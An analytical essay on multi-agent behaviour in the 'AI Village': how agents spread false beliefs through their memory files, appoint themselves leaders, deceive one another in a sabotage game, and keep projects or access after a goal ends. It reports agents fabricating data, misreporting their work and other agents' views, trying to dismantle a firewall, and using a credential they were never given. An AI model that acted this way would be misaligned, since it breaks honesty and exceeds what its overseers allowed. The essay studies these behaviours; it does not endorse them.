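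There are also more ordinary explanations for the Village's good record. Its agents always have a help-desk address in their prompts, so an agent that is stuck can ask a person. They also always run with safeguards against hacking switched on. And although an agent can't finish a goal like "reduce global poverty as much as you can", it can easily make some progress, or judge that it has, by building a website. An agent can't do this when its task has a single right answer that it is blocked from reaching.

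The hypothesis conflates two meanings of "reward". In training, rewards change the model itself. The Village's agents had all been trained before they arrived, so they brought with them whatever their developers' rewards had taught them about finishing tasks by any means. "Reward" can also mean what an agent expects to follow from success or failure this week, which depends on its prompt and its notes. The staff could easily test the effect of these expectations by giving copies of one agent the same impossible goal and telling half of them that their results will decide which agents stay in the Village.

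## Influence over other agents

GLM-5.2 had no access to Opus 4.6's mana, but it may have affected where the mana went by describing the lender's reminders as a pressure campaign. A Village agent can reach other agents much more easily than it can reach people. It needs staff approval to write to a stranger, but it can message every agent in the room with one action in the group chat.

One agent influences another when it gets the other to adopt its beliefs, do the tasks it sets or follow its rules. An agent seeks influence if it acts to bring this about, for instance by claiming a title or repeating an order that others ignored. Its influence is accidental if it says something for another reason and others take it up.

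The number of instructions an agent gives measures only how hard it tries to influence others. If one agent gives 100 instructions in a week and another gives 12, and the others follow ten from each, the two have about the same influence, although the first tried much harder. An agent can also keep influencing others without trying, because a belief it passed on may stay in their memory files after the agent has changed its mind or left the Village.

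### o3's list of 93 people

In spring 2025, when the four agents needed 100 guests for their event, o3 told the others about a contact list of 93 people. The list didn't exist, but every agent came to believe it did. Tekofsky estimates that this took up more than eight hours of each agent's time. The Village ran for two hours each weekday at the time, so that was at least four days of work.

The belief started with a confident claim. When o3 couldn't find real data, it habitually produced plausible placeholders and then forgot they were fake, so it probably believed in the list as firmly as anyone. The other agents agreed, which Tekofsky attributes to sycophancy, the tendency of models to go along with what someone tells them. They also had a reason to accept a list of 93 people, because they were looking for 100 guests.

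Next, agents recorded the claim in several memory files. An agent consolidating its memory might write "o3 has 93 contacts" and leave out that nobody had opened the list. Kozobarich explains that after enough rounds of summarising, only the conclusion remains, and the agent takes it as given in its next session. By then each agent could read about the list in its own notes and see the others planning around it, so it had no obvious reason to check.

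This process makes one claim look like several. Suppose an agent that checks a claim gets the right answer 80% of the time, and the claim starts out as likely to be true as false. If four agents check independently and all confirm it, the odds that it is true are 256 to 1. If one agent checks and confirms it and the other three repeat its answer, the odds are 4 to 1. Apparently no agent had checked o3's list.

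Kozobarich describes a controlled experiment on the same effect. Researchers put agents into group discussions where other agents gave persuasive but false evidence about checkable facts. The agents that heard this evidence later adopted the false claims as memories.

A correction from the staff doesn't always undo such a belief. In another Village incident, the agents hallucinated a document and spent a day searching for it. When people told them it didn't exist, they took this as gaslighting and pointed to logs that proved only that they had searched. In a history of the Village, one of the agents later praised them for trusting "their collective experience over official pronouncements".

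o3 gained nothing from the list. The agents lost days they could have spent inviting real guests, and o3's own goal suffered as much as anyone's. Its influence was large and, as far as the evidence shows, accidental.

### The listener may matter more than the speaker

o3 may have been unusually persuasive, or the other agents may have been easy to persuade. Aiello (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, separated the two possibilities by pairing seven open-weight models on three language-understanding tasks. Each model gave its own answer, then saw the answer and explanation of a model that disagreed. Aiello measured how much this single exchange shifted the probability of each decision.

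The models often abandoned their first answer. How much they changed their answers depended more on the listener's susceptibility than on the speaker's persuasiveness. Model size didn't reliably predict either, and some models that gave almost perfectly consistent answers on their own were among the easiest to sway. Persuasion also varied from pair to pair, so an agent that dominates one group might have little effect in another.

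These were single exchanges about language tasks, without weeks of shared history. They still give a reason not to infer an agent's character from how many others follow it. If every agent in a group believes a false claim, that may be because the listeners are credulous rather than because the speaker is exceptional.

AI Digest has also studied persuasion inside the Village, in *Persuasion in the AI Village: DeepSeek-V3.2 & Gemini 2.5 Pro* (subtitled "Numbermaxxing, patternmaxxing and evangelizing"). DeepSeek and Gemini have both tried to direct the other agents, with mixed success.

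### Agents that put themselves in charge

Gemini 2.5 Pro appointed itself team coordinator while the agents were trying to reduce global poverty. *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* (Kozobarich and Horwitz, 2026) quotes Gemini's messages to the others, including "Your goal is countermanded". Gemini told another agent that it would wait until that agent took responsibility for a document and fixed it. Nobody had given Gemini this authority, so this counts as seeking influence. But it seems to have been pursuing the assigned goal, and a team of agents needs some coordination.

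Gemini had more influence over what the other agents believed. It blamed its misclicks on bugs and gave the supposed bugs impressive names such as "The Seven Layers of Validation Hell". It once led the other agents through a week of debugging in which they recorded 26 bugs. According to Kozobarich and Horwitz, the Claude agents gradually stopped attempting tasks they could do, because Gemini had persuaded them that the environment was broken. Gemini had nothing to gain from discouraging the others and presumably wanted the bugs fixed, so this effect looks accidental.

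The operators say that some models regularly appoint themselves leader. In late summer 2026 they ranked DeepSeek-V3.2 as the bossiest agent in the Village and GPT-5.6 Sol as the least bossy. They also found that neither seeking authority nor getting it correlates with how capable or well aligned a model otherwise is. DeepSeek-V3.2 is an older model, while Sol was among the newest in the Village at the time. This counts against a simple prediction that agents will seek more power as they become more capable, but the Village has only one instance of each model, and each has its own history.

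AI Digest counts how many tasks each agent delegates per hour. If the ranking relies on that count, DeepSeek's position may be partly due to its requests for help with jobs that need a mouse, such as clicking a button. Asking for that kind of help is hardly an attempt to gain power, although it counts as delegation.

The operators also call DeepSeek the most misaligned agent in the Village because it has the highest detected rate of duping other agents, though an agent that misleads others skilfully would be detected less often. AI Digest's *DeepSeek News Wire*, a profile written by a language model, describes DeepSeek more mildly, as a cooperative and apologetic agent that reports progress before it has evidence. For example, DeepSeek said it had run experiments for Kimi K2.6 and later admitted that it had simulated some of them because it lacked the access to run them.

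DeepSeek was also hard to influence. When three agents warned it that scoring its relationships made them resemble entries in a sales database, it apologised, changed the wording and kept scoring. In November 2026, during a project to count the world's AI agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 asked it to stop posting status updates, but it posted eight more after the second request.

Claude Fable 5.2 led that project, according to the memory file in AI Digest's *Kimi K2.6*. Kimi asked permission before starting new work, halted a planned search of Discord when told to, and otherwise answered "standing by" until another agent gave it the go-ahead. So the agent with the most authority over Kimi's work was not the one best known for giving orders. Kimi's deference may be due as much to Kimi as to Fable, as Aiello's results would suggest.

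### Running an election instead of winning it

In January 2026 the staff asked the agents to elect a leader, which gave agents that wanted authority an approved way to get it. All the GPT agents left to run an infrastructure team for the election.

A habit of building tools explains the agents' behaviour better than a plan to control the vote, and it took them away from the contest itself. Whoever runs the systems behind an election may be able to rig it, but the operators report no tampering, and these models had often done the same thing when no office was at stake. Tekofsky's review of 2025 describes OpenAI's agents abandoning several assigned goals to work on spreadsheets or infrastructure, sometimes for weeks.

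### A leader made to order

Tekofsky's *AIs finetune their own leader* (2026) describes how, in late May 2026, the staff asked five agents to create their own leader by fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new examples). GPT-5.5 wrote the first specification, for a manager that would do little more than hand out tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 immediately agreed and proposed a very small model, Qwen3-8B or Llama-3.1-8B. It drafted ten training examples while the others were still working out what the task was.

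Gemini 3.5 Flash suggested a larger model. Opus 4.7 ignored this, assumed that the silent GPT-5.5 agreed with its own choice, and told Kimi K2.6 that the group had nearly reached a consensus, and Kimi accepted. This conflicted with one of Opus 4.7's ten examples, which was about how a leader should avoid forcing a consensus.

This episode is better evidence of influence-seeking than o3's list, because Opus 4.7 misreported other agents' views in a way that got its own proposal adopted. It may have been rushing rather than seeking control. The proposal let the agents start quickly on a model, but the model turned out to be useless. On the tenth attempt they got a version of Qwen running in the Village, where it sent a chat message but couldn't use any other tool.

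On the third day, the staff told the agents to use the most capable model they could fine-tune, and suggested another Kimi K2.6. The agents wanted a leader that was "concise, calm, evidence-seeking, and consensus-building but willing to make reversible decisions". They prompted the existing Kimi to behave that way and trained the new one on 22 distinct examples of its replies. Tekofsky thinks 22 examples might be enough to teach a style, though putting them in the prompt might have worked as well.

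After some confusion about who it was, the leader chose a dashboard of Village activity as the project. It directed the others for 20 hours over five days, often in capital letters, although its specification included "calm". The dashboard worked but wrongly counted Binksmith as one of the agents.

The agents could have voted the leader out at any time but never did. Tekofsky suggests that the leader's orders never to pause left them no time to consider whether it was leading them well. The agents may also have had no complaints, since the project was going well and Gemini 3.5 Flash praised the leader to the end.

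AI Digest's *Fine-Tuned Leader* includes the leader's memory file, which describes the agent as "Permanent leader of #best". The word "permanent" may only distinguish this deployment from an earlier version, which the Village's records list as AI Digest's *[Temporary] Fine-tuned Leader*, although the description sounds like an agent trying to secure its position.

Tekofsky was surprised by how little the agents cared about what their leader could do. Fresh instances gave more thoughtful answers when asked separately about leadership. Gemini 3.5 Flash recommended "Empowerment over Micromanagement", and GPT-5.5 also argued against micromanagement. The Village agents had already been running for dozens of hours, which may have changed what they wanted from a leader. Or the two groups may have differed because the fresh instances only had to answer a question, while the Village agents had to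 finish the job of training a leader example by example.

### Deception on request

In early 2026 the staff gave 12 agents a reason to manipulate one another, as *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* (Tekofsky, 2026) describes. The agents had to build a role-playing video game together, and each secretly rolled a die every morning. Any agent that rolled a one was a saboteur for the day and had to slip a recognisable reference to an egg into the game. The agents could call up to four meetings a day and vote to exclude a suspect for the rest of the day.

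| Agent | What it did when it was a saboteur |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Succeeded on its second try with an egg-like shape that text filters couldn't detect |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Succeeded on its second try |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Tried to defend adding omelettes, and was caught |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Announced its plan in the group chat |
| GPT-5.1 | Planned to write the team's egg scanner, then lost its nerve |
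| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Refused at first, played along later, and was caught |

GPT-5.1's plan is the closest to what theorists of power-seeking describe. The model planned to write the rules for detecting eggs so that it could more easily insert one later, so it sought a position of trust as a means to a different end. This power-seeking was context-bound, because the game had assigned that end. GPT-5.1 didn't carry the plan through.

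The most effective persuasion came from an agent that was not a saboteur. Technical problems had kept GPT-5 quiet on the first day, and its silence made the other agents suspicious. On the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 converted the uneven spacing in one of GPT-5's scripts into the letters E and G, got EGGEEEGEEGGEEG, and treated it as a possible hidden signature. The other agents all voted with DeepSeek to exclude GPT-5, which apologised, although it was never a saboteur during the game.

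The evidence was almost worthless, because a sequence of 14 letters picked at random from E and G contains EGG about 90% of the time. Nobody in the group seems to have checked how likely the pattern was to occur by chance. DeepSeek had been told to find saboteurs, so its influence served the assigned goal, but an innocent agent lost a day's work because of it.

Kozobarich recounts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 posted a progress update admitting that it was a saboteur, then denied having done so when Opus 4.5 noticed. Opus 4.6 produced the timestamped message, but Sonnet 4.5 insisted that the others were confusing its private memory with the public chat. Several agents began to doubt the record, and Opus 4.5 eventually apologised for spreading unverified information. Sonnet 4.5 may have been lying, which would have been good play in the game, or it may have been confused and overturned a correct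 accusation by accident.

The group could also keep to a decision despite contrary evidence from staff. During a game, the agents voted out the Claude Code version of Opus 4.5 after a technical failure. A member of staff confirmed the next day that the failure was real, and the agents acknowledged this but let their vote stand. One recorded that the agent had been "falsely claiming platform issues", a false accusation that could stay on record after the game ended.

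### Agents that said no

Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to be a saboteur. It called the decision ethical, but its reasoning also included the risk that the others would vote it out and stop it from working on the game, so the refusal is weaker evidence of restraint than it might seem. Tekofsky compares this to an AI that refuses to be switched off because it could then no longer pursue its other goals. On that reading, Sonnet 4.6 gave up a chance to deceive others in order to keep its place in the group. Sonnet 4.5 also refused the next day. When both drew the role again, they played along without hesitation, so neither seems to have held a firm objection.

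Sonnet 4.6 had less to gain from a later refusal. In June 2026 the staff set the goal "Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!", because Gemini had spent weeks convinced that an adversary was sabotaging its computer. According to AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), the other agents persuaded it to run basic network tests, which disproved the theory, and it retracted its claims that afternoon. While Gemini was recovering, DeepSeek tried to get it to adopt a performance metric DeepSeek had made up, and Sonnet 4.6 refused to go along.

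Gemini's recovery shows that influence can correct a false belief as well as spread one. Gemini's earlier stories about bugs had spread as the agents repeated them to one another. This time, the other agents gave Gemini something it could test for itself.

It is still hard to predict when an agent will resist another's influence. The operators say that agents sometimes question one another's instructions and sometimes accept them for no clear reason, as when Opus 4.7 accepted GPT-5.5's thin specification for a leader. They suggest that a group of different models might catch some kinds of cheating better than copies of one model, because its members make different mistakes. Opus 4.8's discovery that DeepSeek's seven GitHub comments had never appeared fits this idea, but the unanimous vote against GPT-5 doesn't, because that group was also mixed.

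### What the influence was for

Agents have used their influence for purposes outside their assigned goals. The operators say that DeepSeek tries to recruit other agents to its own schemes instead of working on the goal, and Gemini's week of debugging took the other agents away from their goals. In both cases the agent got attention and labour, which are useful for many goals.

But they used that labour for modest ends. DeepSeek asked others to use its metrics, and Gemini asked them to document bugs that mostly didn't exist. Neither is known to have asked for another agent's credentials, control of a shared account, or authority that would continue into the next goal. The false claims to charities also spread from agent to agent, but the agents were using them to promote a tool they had been told to make useful.

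The operators say they haven't seen agents abandon a stated goal to gather resources or power for the group, though a closer look at the dataset might find it. Researchers could start with AI Digest's record of delegations and separate requests for help with a task from requests that would give the asking agent more access or control. They would also need to check whether anyone complied.

The agents' treatment of newcomers is some evidence of how much they care about lasting influence. A new agent arrives with no memories of the Village, so its first sessions are the best time to shape what it believes. Several agents have independently written onboarding guides for models that hadn't yet joined, but Kozobarich found that they didn't point the new agents to the guides once they arrived.

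## What agents do and keep when a goal ends

While a fundraiser is running, an agent that wants donors for the campaign (a context-bound gatherer) will send much the same emails as one that wants donors for their own sake (an intrinsic gatherer). When the campaign ends, the context-bound gatherer should stop looking for donors, while the intrinsic one should continue.

A goal ends in the AI Village every few weeks, and several times since May 2025 the staff have let the agents choose what to do next. An agent that continues its old project may only be following its old notes. The staff also attached conditions to several of these free weeks. In October 2025, Binksmith ruled out documents, spreadsheets and bug reports, according to AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025). In December he asked the agents not to continue their previous goal, according to AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025). In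 February 2026 the staff urged them not to "sleep, wait, or monitor", according to AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026). When an agent drops a project because staff asked it to, it is hard to tell whether it would have stopped anyway. The holidays of mid-2025 came with fewer conditions, so they are better evidence of whether agents continue by themselves.

### Ten free periods

The table covers ten periods in which agents could choose what to do. For each period, it lists the closest thing to money, reach or control in AI Digest's machine-written summaries.

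| Period | What the agents mostly did | Nearest to money, reach or control |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025, after the fundraiser | Final report, plans for a new campaign | "One-Million-Reach" |
| May 2025, holiday | A 160-sentence story, a hunt for odd Wikipedia articles | None until staff suggested an event |
| June 2025 | Chess, poems, repairs to a browser | A rota for leadership |
| July 2025 | A role-playing game, repairs to the merchandise stores | The stores |
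| Mid-August 2025 | The "Global Data Mosaic" | The Mosaic, one new Twitter account |
| Late August 2025 | The number puzzle 2048, Sudoku, bug reports | An eight-article newsletter |
| October 2025 | Generative art, timelines, a news digest, a NASA picture bot | Art posted on Twitter |
| December 2025 | Dashboards, philosophical letters, a guide to memory | Systems for tracking email contacts |
| February 2026 | Histories of the Village, essays, a handbook, toolkits | An invitation to run more villages |
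| November–December 2026 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | More than a million "field notes" | None |

The agents spent far more of this time making things and documenting the Village than gathering. By this rough count, reach was the main project in two of the ten periods, money took up much of one, and control was never the main project.

"One-Million-Reach", a campaign to reach a million people, came straight after the 2025 fundraiser. According to AI Digest's *Unsupervised agents look back on their previous goal*, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote slogans such as "Amplifying Impact, One Million Strong" and week-by-week outlines for two meme campaigns. o3 set up folders and a task sheet, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted a social media calendar, email templates and an agenda for a kickoff meeting. The summary mentions no public posts for the campaign and no new followers. The agents were expecting another goal and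 seem to have been preparing for it, so they may not have thought of campaigning as finished. When a holiday followed instead, o3 sent everyone looking for quirky Wikipedia articles, such as the one on the Great Emu War, and AI Digest's account of those days doesn't mention the plan again. If the agents had wanted an audience for its own sake, they probably wouldn't have dropped the campaign to look for Wikipedia articles.

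The Global Data Mosaic would have asked people around the world to send in photos with readings of temperature, noise and air quality. The idea came partly from a staff member, Binksmith, who had suggested that the agents explore Twitter and think about uses for a new tool that let them ask people to do physical tasks. Kozobarich describes the agents calling one another's ideas "brilliant" and, within five minutes, adding buried time capsules, a story chain across continents and a launch that would follow the sun through 24 time zones.

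AI Digest reports that after the Twitter suggestion, o3 worked through email checks to open an account, while Claude Opus 4 and Gemini declined. Opus 4 cited "an internal restriction" against creating social media accounts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a Twitter account, with 476 followers. For the Mosaic, o3 made a Google Form that no other agent could open for two days. Once a member of staff found the right link, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet could type in it. The next goal began two days before the planned launch, and the only photo the summary mentions is one of a garden, which Gemini had requested to test the new tool. The agents meant the project to be global, but they put their effort into specifying it and never got as far as finding participants.

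### Carrying on after the contest

The closest example of agents pursuing money after a goal had ended is the July 2025 holiday. The merchandise contest was over, and Binksmith told the agents to do as they pleased with their stores. They spent much of two days fixing the stores. AI Digest reports that customers had pointed out that most shirts came in a single size, and one customer had bought an extra-small that didn't fit. Claude Opus 4's first fix left its shirt available only in 5XL.

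The agents more likely made these repairs in response to complaints than to increase sales. Opus 4 also cut the shirt's price from $32 or more to $20 when somebody in the chat suggested it. Another agent looked for a project to donate to but gave up after struggling with cookie pop-ups. The exception is o3, which began writing a program to record where its store's visitors came from. That information is useful mainly for selling more, but o3 had already spent hours looking for it in the store's menus and may just have wanted to solve the problem.

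The June holiday provides some evidence about control. After their event in the park, the agents reviewed 13 feedback forms, nine of which favoured rotating the leadership. According to AI Digest, o3 drew up a calendar that gave each agent a week in charge and put itself last. In January 2026 DeepSeek-V3.2, the Village's bossiest agent, won an election after a three-way tie and a runoff, and with it the right to choose everyone's goal. AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week’s goal!* describes its week in charge as three days of fixing a text game, then work on a knowledge base.

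In February, Claude Opus 4.5 (2026) published an invitation to set up more agent societies, at the suggestion of Mark Carrigan, a researcher at the University of Manchester. The post advises anyone starting a village to schedule breaks and give agents explicit limits. The invitation could look like an attempt to multiply, but this would be odd advice from an agent that wanted room to expand.

o3 showed real tenacity over a spreadsheet. During the Mosaic it had reported making a table of the agents' browser versions, called the "Environment Matrix". AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to* describes it searching its browser history for this file for days in late August, then asking the help desk to recover it. The staff replied that the sheet "never existed", and o3 set about reconstructing it. It had probably spent the previous week on the same search, since AI Digest's timeline has it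 looking for a spreadsheet while the assigned goal was to complete games. So an agent did hold on to something across a change of goal, but the thing was a list of browser versions for a project that had stalled.

### A million notes from a moth

Claude Sonnet 4.6's latest project, *Field Notes from an Archivist Moth*, is the largest that any agent has chosen for itself. AI Digest's *Claude Sonnet 4.6* explains that during its earlier animal-welfare goal, the agent announced a milestone every 50 to 100 pages, although it had written early on that page count alone didn't improve animals' lives. In November 2026, after the goal ended, it reread its session goals and found that within weeks they had narrowed to increasing a count. It published an essay about this "Proxy Trap". Then, free to choose, it began *Field Notes*, which had reached 1,075,000 notes by 4 December. Its session titles give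 a count of 880,000 an hour earlier, a rate of more than 50 notes a second, so a script presumably wrote them.

The agent stopped adding welfare pages when the goal ended, as a context-bound gatherer should, but it kept accumulating notes that nobody reads. Such notes are of little use for other goals, so Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments don't predict that an agent will collect them. During the welfare goal, the agent had even refused offers of backlinks, the links from other websites that help people find a page. It behaved more like the maze agent that picked up keys it had no chests for.

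The habit may come from the model or from the agent's 1,336 hours in the Village. On a worksheet, Sonnet 4.6 predicted that on a free day it would look up something obscure and "Maybe build something small and visual." It may have done something else because it was trying to fill the day, and its method could always produce more writing. Its session titles include "keep writing to 5pm", which is when the Village closes. Giving a fresh copy the same free weeks would help separate the explanations.

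### Agents that never had a task

Two experiments gave agents no task from the start, so no leftover goal could affect the results. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave six commercial models a memory store and a way to message the operator, and told them that they had no task and could do what they wanted. Each model had three runs of ten cycles, and the software fed the model's closing note from each cycle into the next.

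In seven of the 18 runs, the agent set itself a project. One o3 agent invented an ant-inspired search algorithm and wrote test code it couldn't run. In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. One Gemini 2.5 Pro agent wrongly predicted its own first action in the next cycle. In the other seven runs, the agent wrote philosophy about its own nature. All six GPT-5 and o3 runs were projects and all three Claude Opus 4.1 runs were philosophy, while Grok 4 did something different each time. Szeider used settings that make a model's output less random, which may explain some of the consistency, but Grok varied even with randomness set to zero.

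No agent asked for more capabilities, and none tried to persist beyond its session. The absence of requests is more informative, because the agents could message the operator at any time and Claude Sonnet 4 did so about eight times per run. Still, if agents made such a request in one run in ten on average, there would be about a 15% chance of seeing none in 18 runs. The absence of attempts to persist is less informative because, according to the prompt, the agents' memories would last and the software would restart them after every cycle, so they didn't need to do anything to persist. They also had no access to money or accounts, so they could collect only notes. Opus 4.1 kept about 32 notes per run, and Grok kept fewer than six.

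In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) used a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, which could read and write files and had to propose a task for itself before each run. Their prompt encouraged it to be curious. Left alone for many runs, the agent wrote a calculator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter, several programs for spotting perfect numbers, and a password generator, which is a standard beginner's exercise. The researchers point out that such tasks are common in the model's training data.

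Memory affected what this agent seemed to want. It would propose a task again if it had forgotten to record finishing it, or had saved the result without the task that produced it. An observer could take this repetition for a fixation. When a user asked for more novel tasks, the agent proposed them in the next run, but it didn't save the request, so the change didn't last long. Nachkov and colleagues report these as qualitative observations, without counts.

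AI Digest has also asked the Village's agents which features or resources they would like. Sonnet 4.6 asked for a shared scratchpad and slower conversations. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked for a sandbox for building things together and a "Village Radio" of agents' thoughts. Claude Opus 4.6, according to AI Digest's profile, asked for a lasting shared workspace and somewhere to chat. None of the three asked for money, more computing time or access to anything outside the Village. These answers are slight evidence of the agents' preferences, because models are good at predicting which answers sound harmless, but they are consistent with how the agents spent their free weeks.

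### What agents forget

In the retention formula, the share of contacts an agent keeps can be close to zero. In February 2026, just after the agents had organised a park cleanup, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to email 34 volunteers and found that none of its systems held a contact list. Plans survive little better, as One-Million-Reach showed.

Agents also forget accounts, like the abandoned Twitter account in Binksmith's example, and misjudge what they can do. For weeks in early 2026, the agents believed that only administrators could publish websites from the Village's GitHub organisation. Then Opus 4.6 found an old comment from Binksmith explaining that whoever created a repository could publish a website from it, and the agents' handbook was online within minutes.

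Writing more down hasn't solved the problem. Kozobarich describes agents that record lessons and later rediscover them, and that compile histories nobody reads. She compares this with TerraLingua, where texts stabilised a society's knowledge only if later agents used them. In its first days in the Village, Sonnet 4.6 wrote 52 essays on how agents work together. In the last one it tried to draw together what it called "a series I mostly haven't read".

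Opus 4.6's Liminal Archive, a website of atmospheric rooms, eventually had 44,363 of them. AI Digest's *Build your own interactive world!* (2026) traces the archive to a week in April 2026 when staff asked each agent to build a world and to "keep adding and expanding more and more for the entire week". By the end of that week it had 4,000 rooms. Other agents responded in the same way. Claude Opus 4.5's garden, for example, went from 165 hidden "secrets" to 600,000 in two days.

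The staff's request explains the first 4,000 rooms. The other 40,000 came later, apparently during what AI Digest's profile calls a "maximize your joy" streak. A visitor who spent ten seconds in each room would need 123 hours to see them all. According to the profile, Opus 4.6 forgets its own work and rediscovers it later. This makes it hard to call the behavior hoarding, because hoarders usually know what they have kept. The archive lasts because a web host stores it, whether or not the agent remembers it.

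### Gemini's hostile computer

In an agent's notes, a claim tends to last longer than the doubts about it, as with o3's list of 93 contacts. Suppose, using invented rates, that each rewrite preserves a claim 98% of the time and its caveat 80% of the time. After ten rewrites, the claim has an 82% chance of surviving and the caveat 11%. A guess can therefore end up recorded as fact without anyone deciding that it is one.

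Gemini 2.5 Pro believed for most of a year that something was wrong with its computer. In August 2025 it spent a free week writing "State of the Platform" reports. In September the agents neglected an assigned debate tournament to catalogue bugs, but couldn't reproduce 48% of them. In December, Gemini compiled an "Atlas of Friction", until Binksmith explained that most of its troubles were its own misclicks. It agreed that the atlas rested on "a series of misinterpretations". By April it was planning a world that would simulate sabotage, and in May it reported a "Filesystem Write Revocation attack".

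This is goal drift, in which an agent moves away from its assigned goal even though the goal hasn't changed. By June 2026 it had led to something like a search for power. The staff had assigned Gemini games to play, but it was trying to install Hyphanet, a censorship-resistant network, so that it could publish a "Hostile Environment Manifesto". It was also looking for software to dismantle its firewall. Freedom from restrictions and a channel that nobody can close are useful for many goals. The assigned goal required neither, but both made sense to an agent that thought it was under attack. Gemini's gathering was context-bound because it depended on a false belief in its own notes.

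The other agents' intervention on 22 June ended the theory within nine minutes, according to AI Village's *Saving Gemini*, but the Hyphanet project continued. AI Digest reports that the agents spent the rest of the afternoon helping Gemini install the network, publish a site there and create a new identity, although the blockade Gemini had wanted to get round didn't exist. They helped because the staff had told them to support Gemini. Even so, the answer to the third question is yes, because an agent acquired an account and a channel after losing its original reason for wanting them.

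The operators' accounts differ on whether the correction lasted. AI Village reports that it was still in Gemini's memory a week later, while AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* describes a retraction that "didn't hold for long". Both may be right, because Gemini went from seeing sabotage everywhere to seeing bugs everywhere. In November it reported that a website's search was "completely broken", then conceded that its testing was flawed. The correction had removed the stored belief but not its cause. Gemini still misclicked, and it took each misclick as new evidence that the computer was at fault. In the formula's terms, the agents had emptied the stock once, but the gain per session stayed the same.

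### What stays online

Websites, repositories and credentials don't depend on an agent's notes. In February 2026, GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.6 compiled a directory of 36 sites the agents had published through GitHub. In June, the staff gave the agents databases, a domain name and credentials for running small programs on Cloudflare's servers (AI Digest, *Village Echoes*, 2026). The agents had 13 services online in under 90 minutes.

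Such programs, including Opus 4.6's daily betting program for Manifold, can act while no agent is running. Unless somebody switched that program off when the goal ended in November, it could have kept betting for the agent after the agent had moved on to other work.

An incident at the Village's public event that June shows how access can spread between agents. Guests could post short texts to a projected page, and Gemini 3.5 Flash was responsible for hiding unsuitable ones, but it was paused when two pieces of spam appeared. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was in the other chat room and had a different goal, read about the problem in the chat history, found the moderation key in a configuration file and hid the spam. This helped, and there is no record of anyone objecting, but nobody had given it the job. It could step in only because a key made for one purpose was in a file other agents could find.

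The companies that run the sites have been the main threat to the agents' accounts. By February, GitHub had hidden at least two agents' accounts from the public, and by June it had banned several. The agents moved to GitLab. The share of accounts that survives each session therefore stays near 1 until a company cuts it to zero.

### If agents remembered more

For now, forgetting partly limits what agents can use, as restraint would. If an agent had 50 working logins but remembered only five, a complete list would give it ten times as many logins it could use, without any new sign-ups.

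The agents have begun to make such lists. In May 2026 the staff gave them a one-day goal of improving their memories. AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026) describes the agents converging on one design, a short memory file that points to a larger store. They also agreed on a format for listing what each store contained. Claude Opus 4.6 built a scanner that found more than 118 items in ten repositories. Opus 4.7 had noticed that "rules in memory don't run themselves", so several agents turned their most important rules into scripts they would run at fixed moments.

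Unlike the unread guides, this practice lasted. Sonnet 4.6's memory file from December 2026 still opens with a script to run at the start of every session and another to run before every chat message. The system kept working after the agent lost its GitHub account, because the agent now keeps its store on its own computer and in Google Docs.

With better memory, agents would keep more of their contacts and regain access they had lost track of. It could also help them record a doubt beside the claim it concerns, or note beside a goal's plans that the goal is over. It wouldn't necessarily change what they do, since Sonnet 4.6 had a full written diagnosis of its counting habit and resumed counting immediately.

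Reliable memory would make the agents' behaviour easier to interpret. When an agent loses track of 34 volunteers within days, nobody can tell whether it would have wanted to stay in touch. If an agent with reliable memory discards a list of addresses, it has more likely chosen to do so. Operators would have to revoke old credentials themselves, as Zhu and Cai recommend, because they could no longer count on the agents to forget them.
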